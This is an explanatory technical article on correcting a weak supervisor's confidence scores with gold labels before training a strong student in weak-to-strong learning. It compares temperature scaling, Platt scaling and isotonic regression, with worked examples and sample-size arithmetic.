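# Recalibrating a weak supervisor's confidence on gold labels before training a strong student

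## What is being corrected, and where do the gold labels come in?

Weak-to-strong learning means training a capable model on labels supplied by a less capable model or person. The less capable party is the weak supervisor, the capable model is the strong student, and the large body of data that carries only the supervisor's labels is the pool. People use this approach when trustworthy labels are scarce. For example, a company may be able to pay experts to check a few hundred answers but not a few hundred thousand. AI safety researchers also study it because, if models come to do work that no human can reliably check, all human supervision of those models will be weak supervision.

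A weak supervisor usually gives a confidence score with its verdict. For example, a small classifier that judges whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct might output 0.8, which we would like to read as an 80% chance that the answer is correct. But the scores can be systematically wrong. Perhaps only 65% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. A student trained on these scores may learn the same overconfidence. Recalibration tries to correct the scores before the student is trained, using gold labels, a small set of labels trusted to be correct.

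### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI designed the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how humans might supervise models smarter than humans. Such models weren't available, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one as the student.

For their language tasks, they converted 22 public datasets into yes/no questions. Each multiple-choice question became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer. They then split each dataset in half, keeping items that shared a question or premise together so that the supervisor never labelled a question it had trained on. The supervisor trained on the true (gold) labels of one half and then scored the other half. Its class probabilities became the student's training labels. These are called soft labels because they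 are probabilities, such as 0.8, rather than a plain "yes" or "no". They also trained the large student model on gold labels for the same data, and the accuracy it reached is called the strong ceiling.

The other tasks needed different labels. In chess puzzles, the supervisor supplied only its most likely move, a hard label. In reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer, the supervisor scored each reply, and the soft label was the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

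*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same design at a smaller scale, with 4,000 preference pairs for training weak and strong models on gold labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label, and 4,000 for testing. Neither method corrects the supervisor's probabilities, though Burns and colleagues remark that theirs were typically well calibrated already.

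### The pipeline with a correction in it

Adding the correction gives six steps.

1. Train a weak supervisor on gold labels, or choose an existing model.
2. Run the supervisor on gold items that it did not train on, and record each score beside the true label.
3. Fit a calibration map, a function that turns a raw score into a corrected probability. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression are the usual ways to fit one.
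4. Apply the map to the supervisor's scores on the pool.
5. Train the student on the corrected probabilities as soft labels, or cut them at a threshold and train it on the resulting hard labels.
6. Test the student on gold items that played no part in the earlier steps.

Gold labels can be used to train the supervisor, fit the map and test the student, and each use needs its own items. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) includes a similar separation in its theory of weak supervision, where the clean labels form a sample independent of the weakly labelled data that trains the student.

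The calibration map doesn't change the supervisor's weights, and its only input is the score, so two pool items with the same score always get the same label. Gold labels can also be used to tell such items apart. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a labelled set to train a small network that takes the supervisor's internal activations as input and estimates whether each weak label is correct. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest estimates.

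Step 4 also assumes that the gold items and the pool are alike, because it applies a map fitted on the gold items to the pool. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which popularized temperature scaling, explicitly assumes that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

### Scoring the student

Li and Cai show that reducing the error in the labels doesn't guarantee a better student, at least for students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. They construct two situations in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The results differ because the student filters out large supervisor errors that it can't represent, but not those that it can.

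The customary measure of the student is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

All three quantities are accuracies on the same test set. Suppose the supervisor gets 70% right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student trained on weak labels reaches 82%. The student has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, so PGR is 0.6. A student that copies its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and Burns and colleagues note that plain training on weak labels should lead to this result with unlimited data. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports this in 11 of 19 cases on ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially degraded photographs.

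*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) still uses PGR. Two human researchers spent a week on existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. A team of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days.

PGR can mislead when the method under study corrects the supervisor, because the correction can also move the baseline. In the same example, if a better threshold raises the supervisor's accuracy from 70% to 75% and the student's from 82% to 83%, PGR falls from 0.6 to 8/15, about 0.53, even though the student has improved. A fair comparison keeps the uncorrected supervisor as the baseline or simply reports the accuracies. PGR is also very sensitive to small changes when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. With a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling of 90%, one point of student accuracy changes PGR by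 0.5.

Some papers report a similar measure with a different starting point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which measures progress from the untrained student rather than from the supervisor. In one of their experiments on general-knowledge questions, the supervisor scores 52.6%. The large student scores 79.4% before training, 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 87.0% after training on true labels. Recovery is then 87%, while PGR is 97%. The untrained student would already have a PGR of 78%.

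### When is a score calibrated?

Write y = 1 for an item whose true answer is "yes" and s for the supervisor's score. The scores are calibrated if

P(y = 1 | score = s) = s

for every value of s that occurs. Among items with a score of 0.8, 80% are positive; among items with a score of 0.3, 30% are.

Guo and colleagues state the condition slightly differently, in terms of confidence, the probability the model gives to whichever answer it predicts. A score of 0.2 is then a "no" with confidence 0.8. This definition can miss errors in soft labels, because errors on the two sides can cancel. Suppose a supervisor gives only the scores 0.8 and 0.2, equally often, and its "yes" answers are right 90% of the time and its "no" answers 70%. Its confidence is always 0.8 and its accuracy is 80%, so it satisfies the confidence definition even though both soft labels are 0.1 too low.

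No finite sample contains enough items at exactly 0.8 to check the condition directly. The expected calibration error (ECE) gets round this by grouping items with similar confidence. In each group one takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign, and then averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. Here is a made-up supervisor on 100 gold items:

| Average confidence | Items | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of items |
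|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The ECE is 0.085, or 8.5%, which is typical. Guo and colleagues found that most of the image and text classifiers they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10% before correction.

Two other measures evaluate each item separately and need no groups. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the true answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If an item's score is 0.8 and the answer is "yes", the log loss is 0.22 and the Brier score is 0.04; if the answer is "no", they are 1.61 and 0.64. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If the score is 0.99 and the answer is "no", the log loss is 4.61, while the Brier score can never exceed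 1. In expectation, both are lowest when the scores equal the true probabilities, so they are natural objectives for fitting a calibration map.

### Calibrated and useless, or miscalibrated and excellent

Calibration does not capture discrimination, which matters a lot for training a student. Discrimination is how well scores rank positive items above negative ones, whatever the scale of the scores. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive item scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. AUC is 0.5 for scores with no information and 1 for a perfect ranking.

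If half the items in a pool are positive, a supervisor that gives every item 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its labels are worthless. A supervisor that gives every positive item 0.45 and every negative item 0.40 ranks them perfectly, but its ECE is 0.475 (with the two scores in separate groups), and a cutoff of 0.5 labels every item negative. Log loss (0.69 for the first supervisor and 0.65 for the second) and Brier score (0.25 and 0.23) hardly distinguish the two.

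Gold labels distinguish the two cases. A map that sends 0.45 to 1 and 0.40 to 0 makes the ranker's predictions perfect, and so does moving the threshold to 0.42. No map can help the constant supervisor, because a function of a constant is another constant. Recalibration can recover information that the scores already hold in a distorted form, but it can't add any.

This is why a single summary number is a poor guide. *Probability calibration*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, warns that log loss and Brier score mix calibration, discrimination and the inherent randomness of the data, so a model with a lower Brier score may be worse calibrated. For example, Uzunoğlu and colleagues' estimates of whether a weak label is correct have nearly the same AUC and ECE on general-knowledge questions (0.92 and 0.03) as on chess puzzles (0.91 and 0.02), but the Brier scores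 are 0.07 and 0.11. A likely reason is that the share of correct labels differs between the two tasks.

The warning applies to comparisons between different supervisors. Applying a strictly increasing map to one supervisor's confidences doesn't change their ranking, so any resulting change in log loss or Brier score on fresh gold items comes from calibration alone.

### Why the supervisor's training items cannot calibrate it

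Gold labels are expensive, but the supervisor's training set is a poor substitute for new ones when fitting the map, because a model's scores on items it has trained on can be very different from its scores on the pool. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) tracks an image classifier large enough to memorise its training set over the course of training. Early on, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, even though it got more than 20% of the test images wrong. Later, its ECE went to zero on the training images but rose towards the test error on the test images.

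Simple arithmetic explains that climb. A model that has memorised its training items gives each of them a confidence near 1 and is right every time, so it is calibrated on those items. If it still gives a confidence near 1 on new items but is wrong, say, one time in five, its overconfidence there is about 0.2, which cannot be detected from the training items.

Fitting the map on the same gold labels that trained the supervisor can make its calibration worse. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that if a classifier makes no mistakes on the items used to fit a temperature, log loss keeps falling as the probabilities sharpen, so the best temperature is effectively zero. Every soft label in the pool would then become 0 or 1. The scikit-learn guide describes a milder form of the same bias, in which the map's outputs lie closer to 0 and 1 than they should. Its remedy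 for scarce labels is cross-validation, which means training on all parts of the gold data but one, scoring the part left out, repeating this for each part, and fitting the map on those held-out scores.

### Two things called temperature

Classifiers compute raw numbers called logits and convert them into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before the conversion pulls the probabilities towards an even split, while a T below 1 makes them more extreme. Calibrating means choosing the T that minimises log loss on held-out gold labels. Changing T doesn't change which answer is most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

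Knowledge distillation, the older practice of training a small model to imitate a large one, also uses a temperature. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced it to make use of the information in the teacher's very small probabilities. The teacher might give an image of a handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. The ratio carries information about the shape of that particular 2, but probabilities so close to zero barely affect training. A high temperature makes them large enough to matter. In their digit experiment, a small network made 146 test errors with ordinary training and 74 when it also matched the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20; the large network itself made 67. For much smaller students, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. They judged temperatures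 by how well the student did and did not check whether answers to which the teacher gave 80% probability were right 80% of the time.

The procedures also differ in how they treat the student. Hinton and colleagues apply the same high temperature to teacher and student during training, then return the student to a temperature of 1. If the supervisor's logit on a yes/no item is 4, its probability is 0.98, and a temperature of 2 softens the target to 0.88 under either procedure. In distillation the student's logit is also halved during training, so it must reach 4 to match the target, and the student's probability rises to 0.98 once the temperature returns to 1. With a calibration temperature only the supervisor's logit is divided, so the student matches the target with a logit of 2 and its probability stays at 0.88. A distillation temperature can therefore pass on all of the supervisor's overconfidence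 to the student, and readers can't tell from "temperature = 2" in a training script whether the supervisor has been calibrated.

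## How do temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression correct the scores?

The three methods fit different kinds of calibration map. The formulas are simplest when the score is a logit, z. For a yes/no item with probability p, the logit is z = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the sigmoid function converts it back to a probability, p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 have logits of 0, 1.39 and 2.94, and probabilities below 0.5 have negative logits.

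### Temperature scaling

q = σ(z/T)

Here q is the corrected probability and T is the temperature, a single positive number chosen to minimise the average log loss on the gold items. Suppose a supervisor gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 but gets only 80% of the gold items right:

| T | Corrected confidence | Average log loss on gold items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.640 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.524 |
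| 2.12 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.515 |

The loss is lowest when the corrected confidence equals the accuracy, which happens at T = 2.94/1.39 ≈ 2.12. The same T moves a score of 0.99 to 0.90 and a score of 0.60 to 0.55, even though no gold item had either score. The method assumes that the supervisor's logits are all inflated by the same factor. If they aren't, the fitted T is a compromise between scores that need different corrections.

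Mattei and Loureiro show that log loss is a convex function of 1/T, with exactly one minimum as long as the supervisor gets at least one gold item wrong, so T is easy to find. At that minimum, the actual log loss equals the log loss expected if the corrected probabilities were true. In the example, a supervisor that really was right 95% of the time would have a log loss of 0.199, but the actual loss is 0.640. Raising T increases the expected loss and reduces the actual loss until they meet at 0.500. To stop T from falling to zero when the supervisor makes no mistakes, Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding values below 1 or adding a little regularisation.

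The method doesn't need access to the logits, because the same correction can be written in terms of the probability:

q = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

It also works, then, for a supervisor behind an interface that returns only probabilities.

Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration when they proposed it for neural networks. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the multiplier 1/T to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Guo and colleagues' contribution was to show how well it works. For one large image classifier with 100 classes, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it only to 5.0%. On a yes/no sentiment task, isotonic regression did slightly better, cutting the ECE from 6.63% to 1.65%, compared with 1.84% for temperature scaling.

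### Platt scaling

q = σ(az + b)

The slope a does the work of 1/T, and the offset b is new. Platt (1999) devised the method for support vector machines, classifiers whose output is an unbounded number rather than a probability. Fitting a and b amounts to logistic regression with one input, the supervisor's score. (Platt wrote the formula with the opposite signs, so his slope is normally negative.)

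Platt also changed the targets. Instead of 1 and 0, the fit uses

t₊ = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for positive items and t₋ = 1/(N₋ + 2) for negative items,

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative gold items. With 40 positives and 10 negatives the targets are 0.976 and 0.083. This prevents the slope from running off to infinity when the scores separate the gold items perfectly, which happens easily in a small sample. Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, gave an improved fitting algorithm that provably converges and avoids numerical difficulties.

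The offset matters when a supervisor leans towards one answer. Suppose a supervisor learned from data in which half the items were positive, and it gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, which were calibrated on that data. In the pool, only 20% of items are positive. A gold sample of 1,000 pool items would look like this:

| Score | Items | Positive | Share positive | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
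|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 320 | 160 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 680 | 40 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Temperature scaling leaves the scores unchanged, because the supervisor's confidence is always 0.8 and it gets 800 of the 1,000 items right, so the best T is exactly 1. Platt scaling gives a slope of 1 and an offset of −1.39 (ignoring the smoothed targets, which hardly matter with so many items). Bayes' rule gives the same correction. When the share of positives drops from a half to a fifth, the odds that any given item is positive fall to a quarter of what they were, and ln(1/4) = −1.39.

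The average soft label also falls from 0.39 to 0.20, the true share of positives, because minimizing log loss makes the average output of a map with a free offset equal the average target. Temperature scaling does not guarantee this, and Mattei and Loureiro warn that changing T can have unexpected effects on class proportions.

Are a slope and an offset enough? Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, work out the answer for a simple case in which the logits of positive items follow one bell curve and those of negative items another. Call the means m₊ and m₋ and the standard deviations s₊ and s₋. Bayes' rule then gives the true log-odds at z as

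cz² + az + b, where c = 1/(2s₋²) − 1/(2s₊²).

If the two curves are equally wide, c is zero and Platt scaling is exactly right, with a = (m₊ − m₋)/s². Temperature scaling is exactly right only if b is also zero. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, this happens when the two averages are the same distance from zero on opposite sides. If the averages are 3 and −1 and both standard deviations are 2, then a = 1 and b = −1, so every logit is one unit too high, which no value of T can correct.

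If the widths differ, the right map contains the squared term, and Berta and colleagues call the resulting three-parameter method quadratic scaling. They tested it on predictions from seven kinds of model on 104 yes/no datasets of tabular data. Log loss fell by 0.014 on average with temperature scaling, 0.015 with Platt scaling and 0.018 with quadratic scaling. The difference between temperature and Platt scaling was not statistically significant. A drawback of quadratic scaling for labelling is that it can give the most extreme scores a lower probability than more moderate ones, because a parabola changes direction.

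A larger comparison, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It tested dozens of calibration methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. On yes/no tasks, the best methods on average were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration, which has separate slopes for ln p and ln(1 − p) as well as an offset. The main update to Guo and colleagues' advice to use temperature scaling by default is that an offset is usually worth including on yes/no tasks. But the gains were small where the models were already good. On the older tabular models, the best method beat about 60% of its rivals on a typical task, and leaving the scores alone beat about 50%. The benchmark covers tables and images but not language models, so it's only indirect evidence about the supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments.

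Platt scaling can fit badly if it is given the probability p instead of the logit, which is how *CalArena* ran the scikit-learn version. The formula σ(ap + b) then changes the supervisor's scores even if they are already calibrated. For example, if a and b are set so that 0.8 and 0.2 stay the same, scores of 0.99 and 1 both become 0.91. In *CalArena* this version made the older tabular models worse, while the version that uses logits was among the best methods overall.

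The other mistake is to assume that the optimiser has converged. In 2025 tests, Berta and colleagues found that Guo and colleagues' published code often failed to converge and raised average log loss on the yes/no tasks by 0.004, while a sound implementation of the same formula lowered it by 0.014. The code has since been fixed, but it's still worth checking that the fitted map has a lower log loss on the gold items than the raw scores.

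### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression drops the formula. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), in *Transforming Classifier Scores into Accurate Multiclass Probability Estimates*, introduced it as a calibration method. It looks for the function g that minimises the squared error on the gold items,

Σ (yᵢ − g(sᵢ))²,

subject to one condition: a higher score must never get a lower probability.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm solves this exactly and is simple enough to run by hand. For example, ten gold items sorted by score might have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1.

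1. Start with the labels themselves as estimates. Going up the list, the first drop is between the third item (1) and the fourth (0).
2. Replace both with their average. The estimates are now 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1.
3. The next drop is between the fifth item (1) and the sixth (0). Average them too, which gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1.
4. Nothing drops any more, so stop. If an average had come out below the block before it, the algorithm would have merged those two blocks as well, and so on down the list.

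With some made-up scores, the result looks like this. The last column belongs to a variant explained below.

| Score | Gold label | Isotonic | Centred isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.41 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

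The values at both ends are far too certain. Every pool item that scores above 0.71 would get a soft label of 1 based on four gold items. If the true rate in that range were 80%, all four would still be positive 41% of the time. The 0 at the bottom is based on just two gold items. More gold labels reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the top output is exactly 1 whenever the highest-scoring gold item is positive, and the bottom output is exactly 0 whenever the lowest-scoring one is negative.

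A single wrong prediction made with a probability of 0 or 1 makes log loss infinite. In the 2025 tests by Berta and colleagues, isotonic regression improved the average Brier score slightly more than temperature scaling did, but raised log loss by 0.09. A simple remedy is to clip the outputs, for example to between 0.02 and 0.98, though the limits are a guess.

A more principled remedy is the Venn–Abers method, one of those in *CalArena*. It runs isotonic regression twice on the gold items plus the pool item, labelling the pool item negative in the first run and positive in the second. The two runs give the item probabilities p₀ and p₁, and its soft label is p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). For a pool item that scores above 0.97 in the example, the extra negative lowers the top block to 4/5, so p₀ = 0.8, while the extra positive leaves the block at 1, so p₁ = 1. The soft label is 1/1.2, or 0.83, which is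 a much more sensible estimate than 1 when the evidence is four positives out of four. For an item below 0.05, the soft label is 0.25 rather than 0.

The flat stretches are a second problem. Items at 0.30 and 0.62 get the same label, although the supervisor ranked one well above the other. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, explain these ties using the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives above a threshold against the share of negatives above it, as the threshold moves down. Isotonic regression is equivalent to bridging each dent in the curve with a straight line, and each line corresponds to one block of tied items. A tie therefore marks a range in which the gold labels didn't support the supervisor's ranking. On the ten gold items, the ties raise the AUC from 0.875 to 0.917. But the block contains only two positives and two negatives, so the dent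 could easily be due to chance. If it is, the ties would discard real information on new items.

Centred isotonic regression keeps the blocks but assigns each block's value only to the block's average score, then joins these points with straight lines. This separates the four tied items, as the table shows, though the ends stay at 0 and 1. The centred version did better than standard isotonic regression in *CalArena*. Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth maps generally beat stepped ones, and that ECE doesn't reveal this because stepped maps do well on it even when they make the predictions worse overall.

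### Which errors can each method repair?

| | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers to fit | 1 | 2 | One per block; the data set how many |
| Errors it can repair | Uniform over- or underconfidence | The same, plus a lean towards "yes" or "no" | Any error that leaves the ranking right |
| Ranking | Kept | Kept if a is positive | Never reversed, but partly merged |
| New ties | None | None | Many |
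| Logit that becomes 0.5 | 0 | −b/a | Wherever the steps cross 0.5 |

The last row matters for hard labels because a map that moves the 0.5 point also changes some of the supervisor's answers. In the Platt example above, the items scored 0.8 went from a clear "yes" to even odds.

Some errors can't be corrected by either temperature scaling or Platt scaling. Suppose a supervisor gives a score of 0.6 when the true rate is 0.5, and a score of 0.9 when the true rate is 0.99. It's overconfident at 0.6, which calls for a T above 1, and underconfident at 0.9, which calls for a T below 1. If it also makes the mirror-image errors, giving 0.4 when the true rate is 0.5 and 0.1 when the true rate is 0.01, Platt scaling's offset doesn't help either. Isotonic regression can correct all of these errors, but it gives 0.4 and 0.6 the same corrected score, and it needs many more gold labels to be reliable.

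*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compares the three methods on data about which customers leave a telephone company. The classifiers were ensembles of decision trees, trained with extra weight on the rarer class, and their scores formed two clumps. Temperature scaling failed to correct the scores. Isotonic regression worked best for four of the five models. Platt scaling roughly halved the ECE of the two worst-calibrated models but made an already well-calibrated one slightly worse. The paper attributes temperature scaling's failure to the clumps. The extra weight may have contributed at least as much, because it inflates the odds of the rare class by a roughly constant factor, and correcting that requires an offset, which temperature scaling lacks.

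All three methods assume that the supervisor ranks items correctly, so they can't help when, for example, items scored 0.9 are positive less often than items scored 0.7. *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (2022) calls this assumption the key limitation of isotonic regression and proposes a method that relaxes it. But the assumption often helps. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues used a small tree-based model as a calibration map, and it improved when they forced it to respect the supervisor's ranking. With few gold labels, an apparent reversal in the ranking is more often noise than a real fault in the supervisor.

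### More than two classes

The supervisor has a logit for each of K possible answers, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same T. Vector scaling gives each class its own slope and offset, and matrix scaling lets every corrected logit depend on all the original ones, which takes K(K + 1) parameters, or 20 for four answers and 10,100 for a hundred. Dirichlet calibration is matrix scaling on log-probabilities, with a penalty on the cross-class terms and the offsets. With so many parameters, matrix scaling overfits badly. On the 100-class image classifier mentioned earlier, Guo and colleagues found that it raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. Berta and colleagues (2025) reduce this overfitting with penalties that grow weaker as gold labels accumulate. Over 1,365 multi-class experiments, their version lowered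 log loss by 0.021 on average, against 0.015 for temperature scaling, while unpenalised matrix scaling raised it by 0.064. Temperature scaling still has the advantage that it never changes the supervisor's top answer, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that it's the only map in this linear family with that guarantee.

The older approach, which Zadrozny and Elkan used, calibrates each class separately against all the others and then combines the results. It extends isotonic regression to any number of classes, but the separate fits can distort the classes' relative probabilities. In *CalArena* it did well with three classes and badly with a thousand, where every version except Platt scaling made the predictions worse.

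### Preference pairs

In reward modelling, z is the difference between the two replies' rewards, r(A) − r(B), and σ(z) is the probability that people prefer A. Nothing about the pair depends on which reply comes first, so if the order is swapped, z should become −z and the soft label q should become 1 − q. For Platt scaling this requires

σ(−az + b) = 1 − σ(az + b) = σ(−az − b),

which holds only if b = 0. Symmetry rules out the offset and leaves T. If the supervisor typically gives a difference of 3, a probability of 0.95, and people agree with it 80% of the time, then T = 3/1.39, or about 2.2. Dividing every reward by 2.2 has the same effect, so calibration here just sets the units in which the supervisor measures reward.

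Ignoring the symmetry can ruin the fit. Preference datasets often store the preferred reply first, so every gold label is a 1. Platt scaling with ordinary targets would then push the offset up without limit and predict that the first reply always wins. Temperature scaling is safe because swapping the two replies and flipping the label leaves the log loss unchanged. Isotonic regression is safe if the data includes every pair twice, once in each order, though this doesn't double the evidence. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses both temperature scaling and isotonic regression as baselines on several datasets, including HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies.

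A language model that reads both replies in one prompt and picks the better one may favour whichever comes first, and an offset would then measure a real bias. It's better to run each pair in both orders, take half the difference between the two logits for "the first reply is better", and fit T to the result. Taking the difference cancels any constant bias towards the first reply.

### What the gold labels record

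All these methods treat the gold label as the truth. But people disagree about many preference pairs and ordinary questions, and a gold label that records the majority verdict hides the disagreement. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted on single labels with temperatures fitted on the full spread of human answers, using photographs with about 51 annotations each and sentence pairs with 100. The temperature fitted on the full spread was higher in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. The difference in Brier score averaged 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentence pairs, and isotonic regression showed the same pattern.

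Those figures probably overstate the effect, because the second temperature was fitted on the same kind of items as the test, using the same score, and the sentence pairs were unusually ambiguous. Still, the underlying problem is real, and it comes from the majority vote rather than from using a single label per item. If seven annotators in ten would say "yes", a majority vote records "yes" every time, whereas one randomly chosen annotator would say "yes" 70% of the time. Log loss on such randomly chosen labels has the same expected value as log loss on the full distribution of labels, so a map fitted on them targets that distribution without any extra annotation.

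Sometimes the gold labels are all of one kind, for instance when reviewers confirm correct answers but never record wrong ones. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, build on an identity that makes calibration possible even then, provided one knows the share π of positives in the pool. Treat every pool item as a negative, compute the average loss, and then correct for the positives among them. For Platt scaling with log loss, this comes down to minimising

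(average of ln(1 + e^(az + b)) over the pool) − π × (average of az + b over the gold positives).

The result depends heavily on π. If the assumed share is wrong, the average soft label will be wrong too.

### Getting a score from a generative supervisor

Unlike a classifier, a model that writes text doesn't produce a logit directly. The usual solution is to ask it a question with a one-word answer and take the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. If these are 0.60 and 0.15, with the rest spread over other words, then z = ln(0.60/0.15) = 1.39 and the score is 0.8. Software may already have applied a sampling temperature to these probabilities. This does no harm as long as the setting is the same for the gold items and the pool, because the fitted T or slope compensates for it.

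Mattei and Loureiro report that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning both make calibration worse. Reasoning causes a problem for the next-word method because once the model has written an argument for "yes", the probability of "yes" as the next word will be close to 1, even if the argument is weak. One can instead sample several chains of reasoning and count how many end in "yes". If k out of n do, using (k + 1)/(n + 2) as the score avoids infinite logits when all the samples agree.

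The other option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This also works for human supervisors and for models whose provider hides the token probabilities. The number usually refers to the answer given, so 90% confidence in "no" should be converted to a score of 0.1 for "yes" before the fit. Otherwise the labels in the fit are "right" and "wrong" rather than "yes" and "no", and an offset will raise or lower confidence in both answers instead of correcting a lean towards one. Stated confidences also tend to be round numbers, so many items end up with the same soft label.

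There is some evidence that stated or measured confidence can be a poor starting point for these corrections. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) applied several of these maps to the confidences of language models that labelled social science data. Platt scaling and beta calibration cut the calibration error, often from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but nearly all the corrected scores ended up close together. The paper recommends temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking, but Platt scaling with a positive slope does too. The scores probably ended up close together because the original confidences had little to do with whether the labels were right, so a well-calibrated map has to move them all close to the average accuracy. Temperature scaling can only pull them towards an even split between the answers, so it leaves more of the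 spread and more of the calibration error in place.

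## How many gold labels does the correction need, and how can it be checked?

A calibration map is estimated from a sample of gold items, so a different sample would give a slightly different map. The arithmetic here assumes that the gold items are a random sample of the pool. If the gold set contains only easy items, labeling more easy items won't reduce the resulting errors.

Take one confidence group first. If the supervisor is right on a share p of the pool items in the group, and n gold labels fall into it, the accuracy observed on those labels has a standard error of

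√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the standard error is √(0.16/50) = 0.057, or 5.7 points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the true accuracy could be from about 69% to 91%. Reducing the standard error to 3 points takes 0.16/0.03², or about 180 labels, and reducing it to 1 point takes 1,600. These counts are per group, so ten groups at 3 points each would need about 1,800 labels. The size of the pool hardly matters, and 180 labels give about the same precision for a million items as for ten thousand.

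### Why a formula needs fewer labels

Temperature scaling gets by with far fewer because every gold item, whatever its score, helps to determine T. Suppose there are 400 gold items, 50 at each of the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and that the scores are already calibrated. The corrected scores would have these standard errors, in points:

| Score | Average of the 50 labels at that score | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
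|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

For temperature scaling, the standard error of 1/T is about 0.10 here, calculated as one over the square root of the sum of z²p(1 − p) over the gold items. Multiplying this standard error by an item's |z|p(1 − p) gives the standard error of its corrected score.

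Isotonic regression behaves more like the first column. A block of m tied items has roughly the error of an average of m labels, and the blocks at the two ends are often very small. Its error also shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels rather than the square root, so halving it takes about eight times as many labels instead of four.

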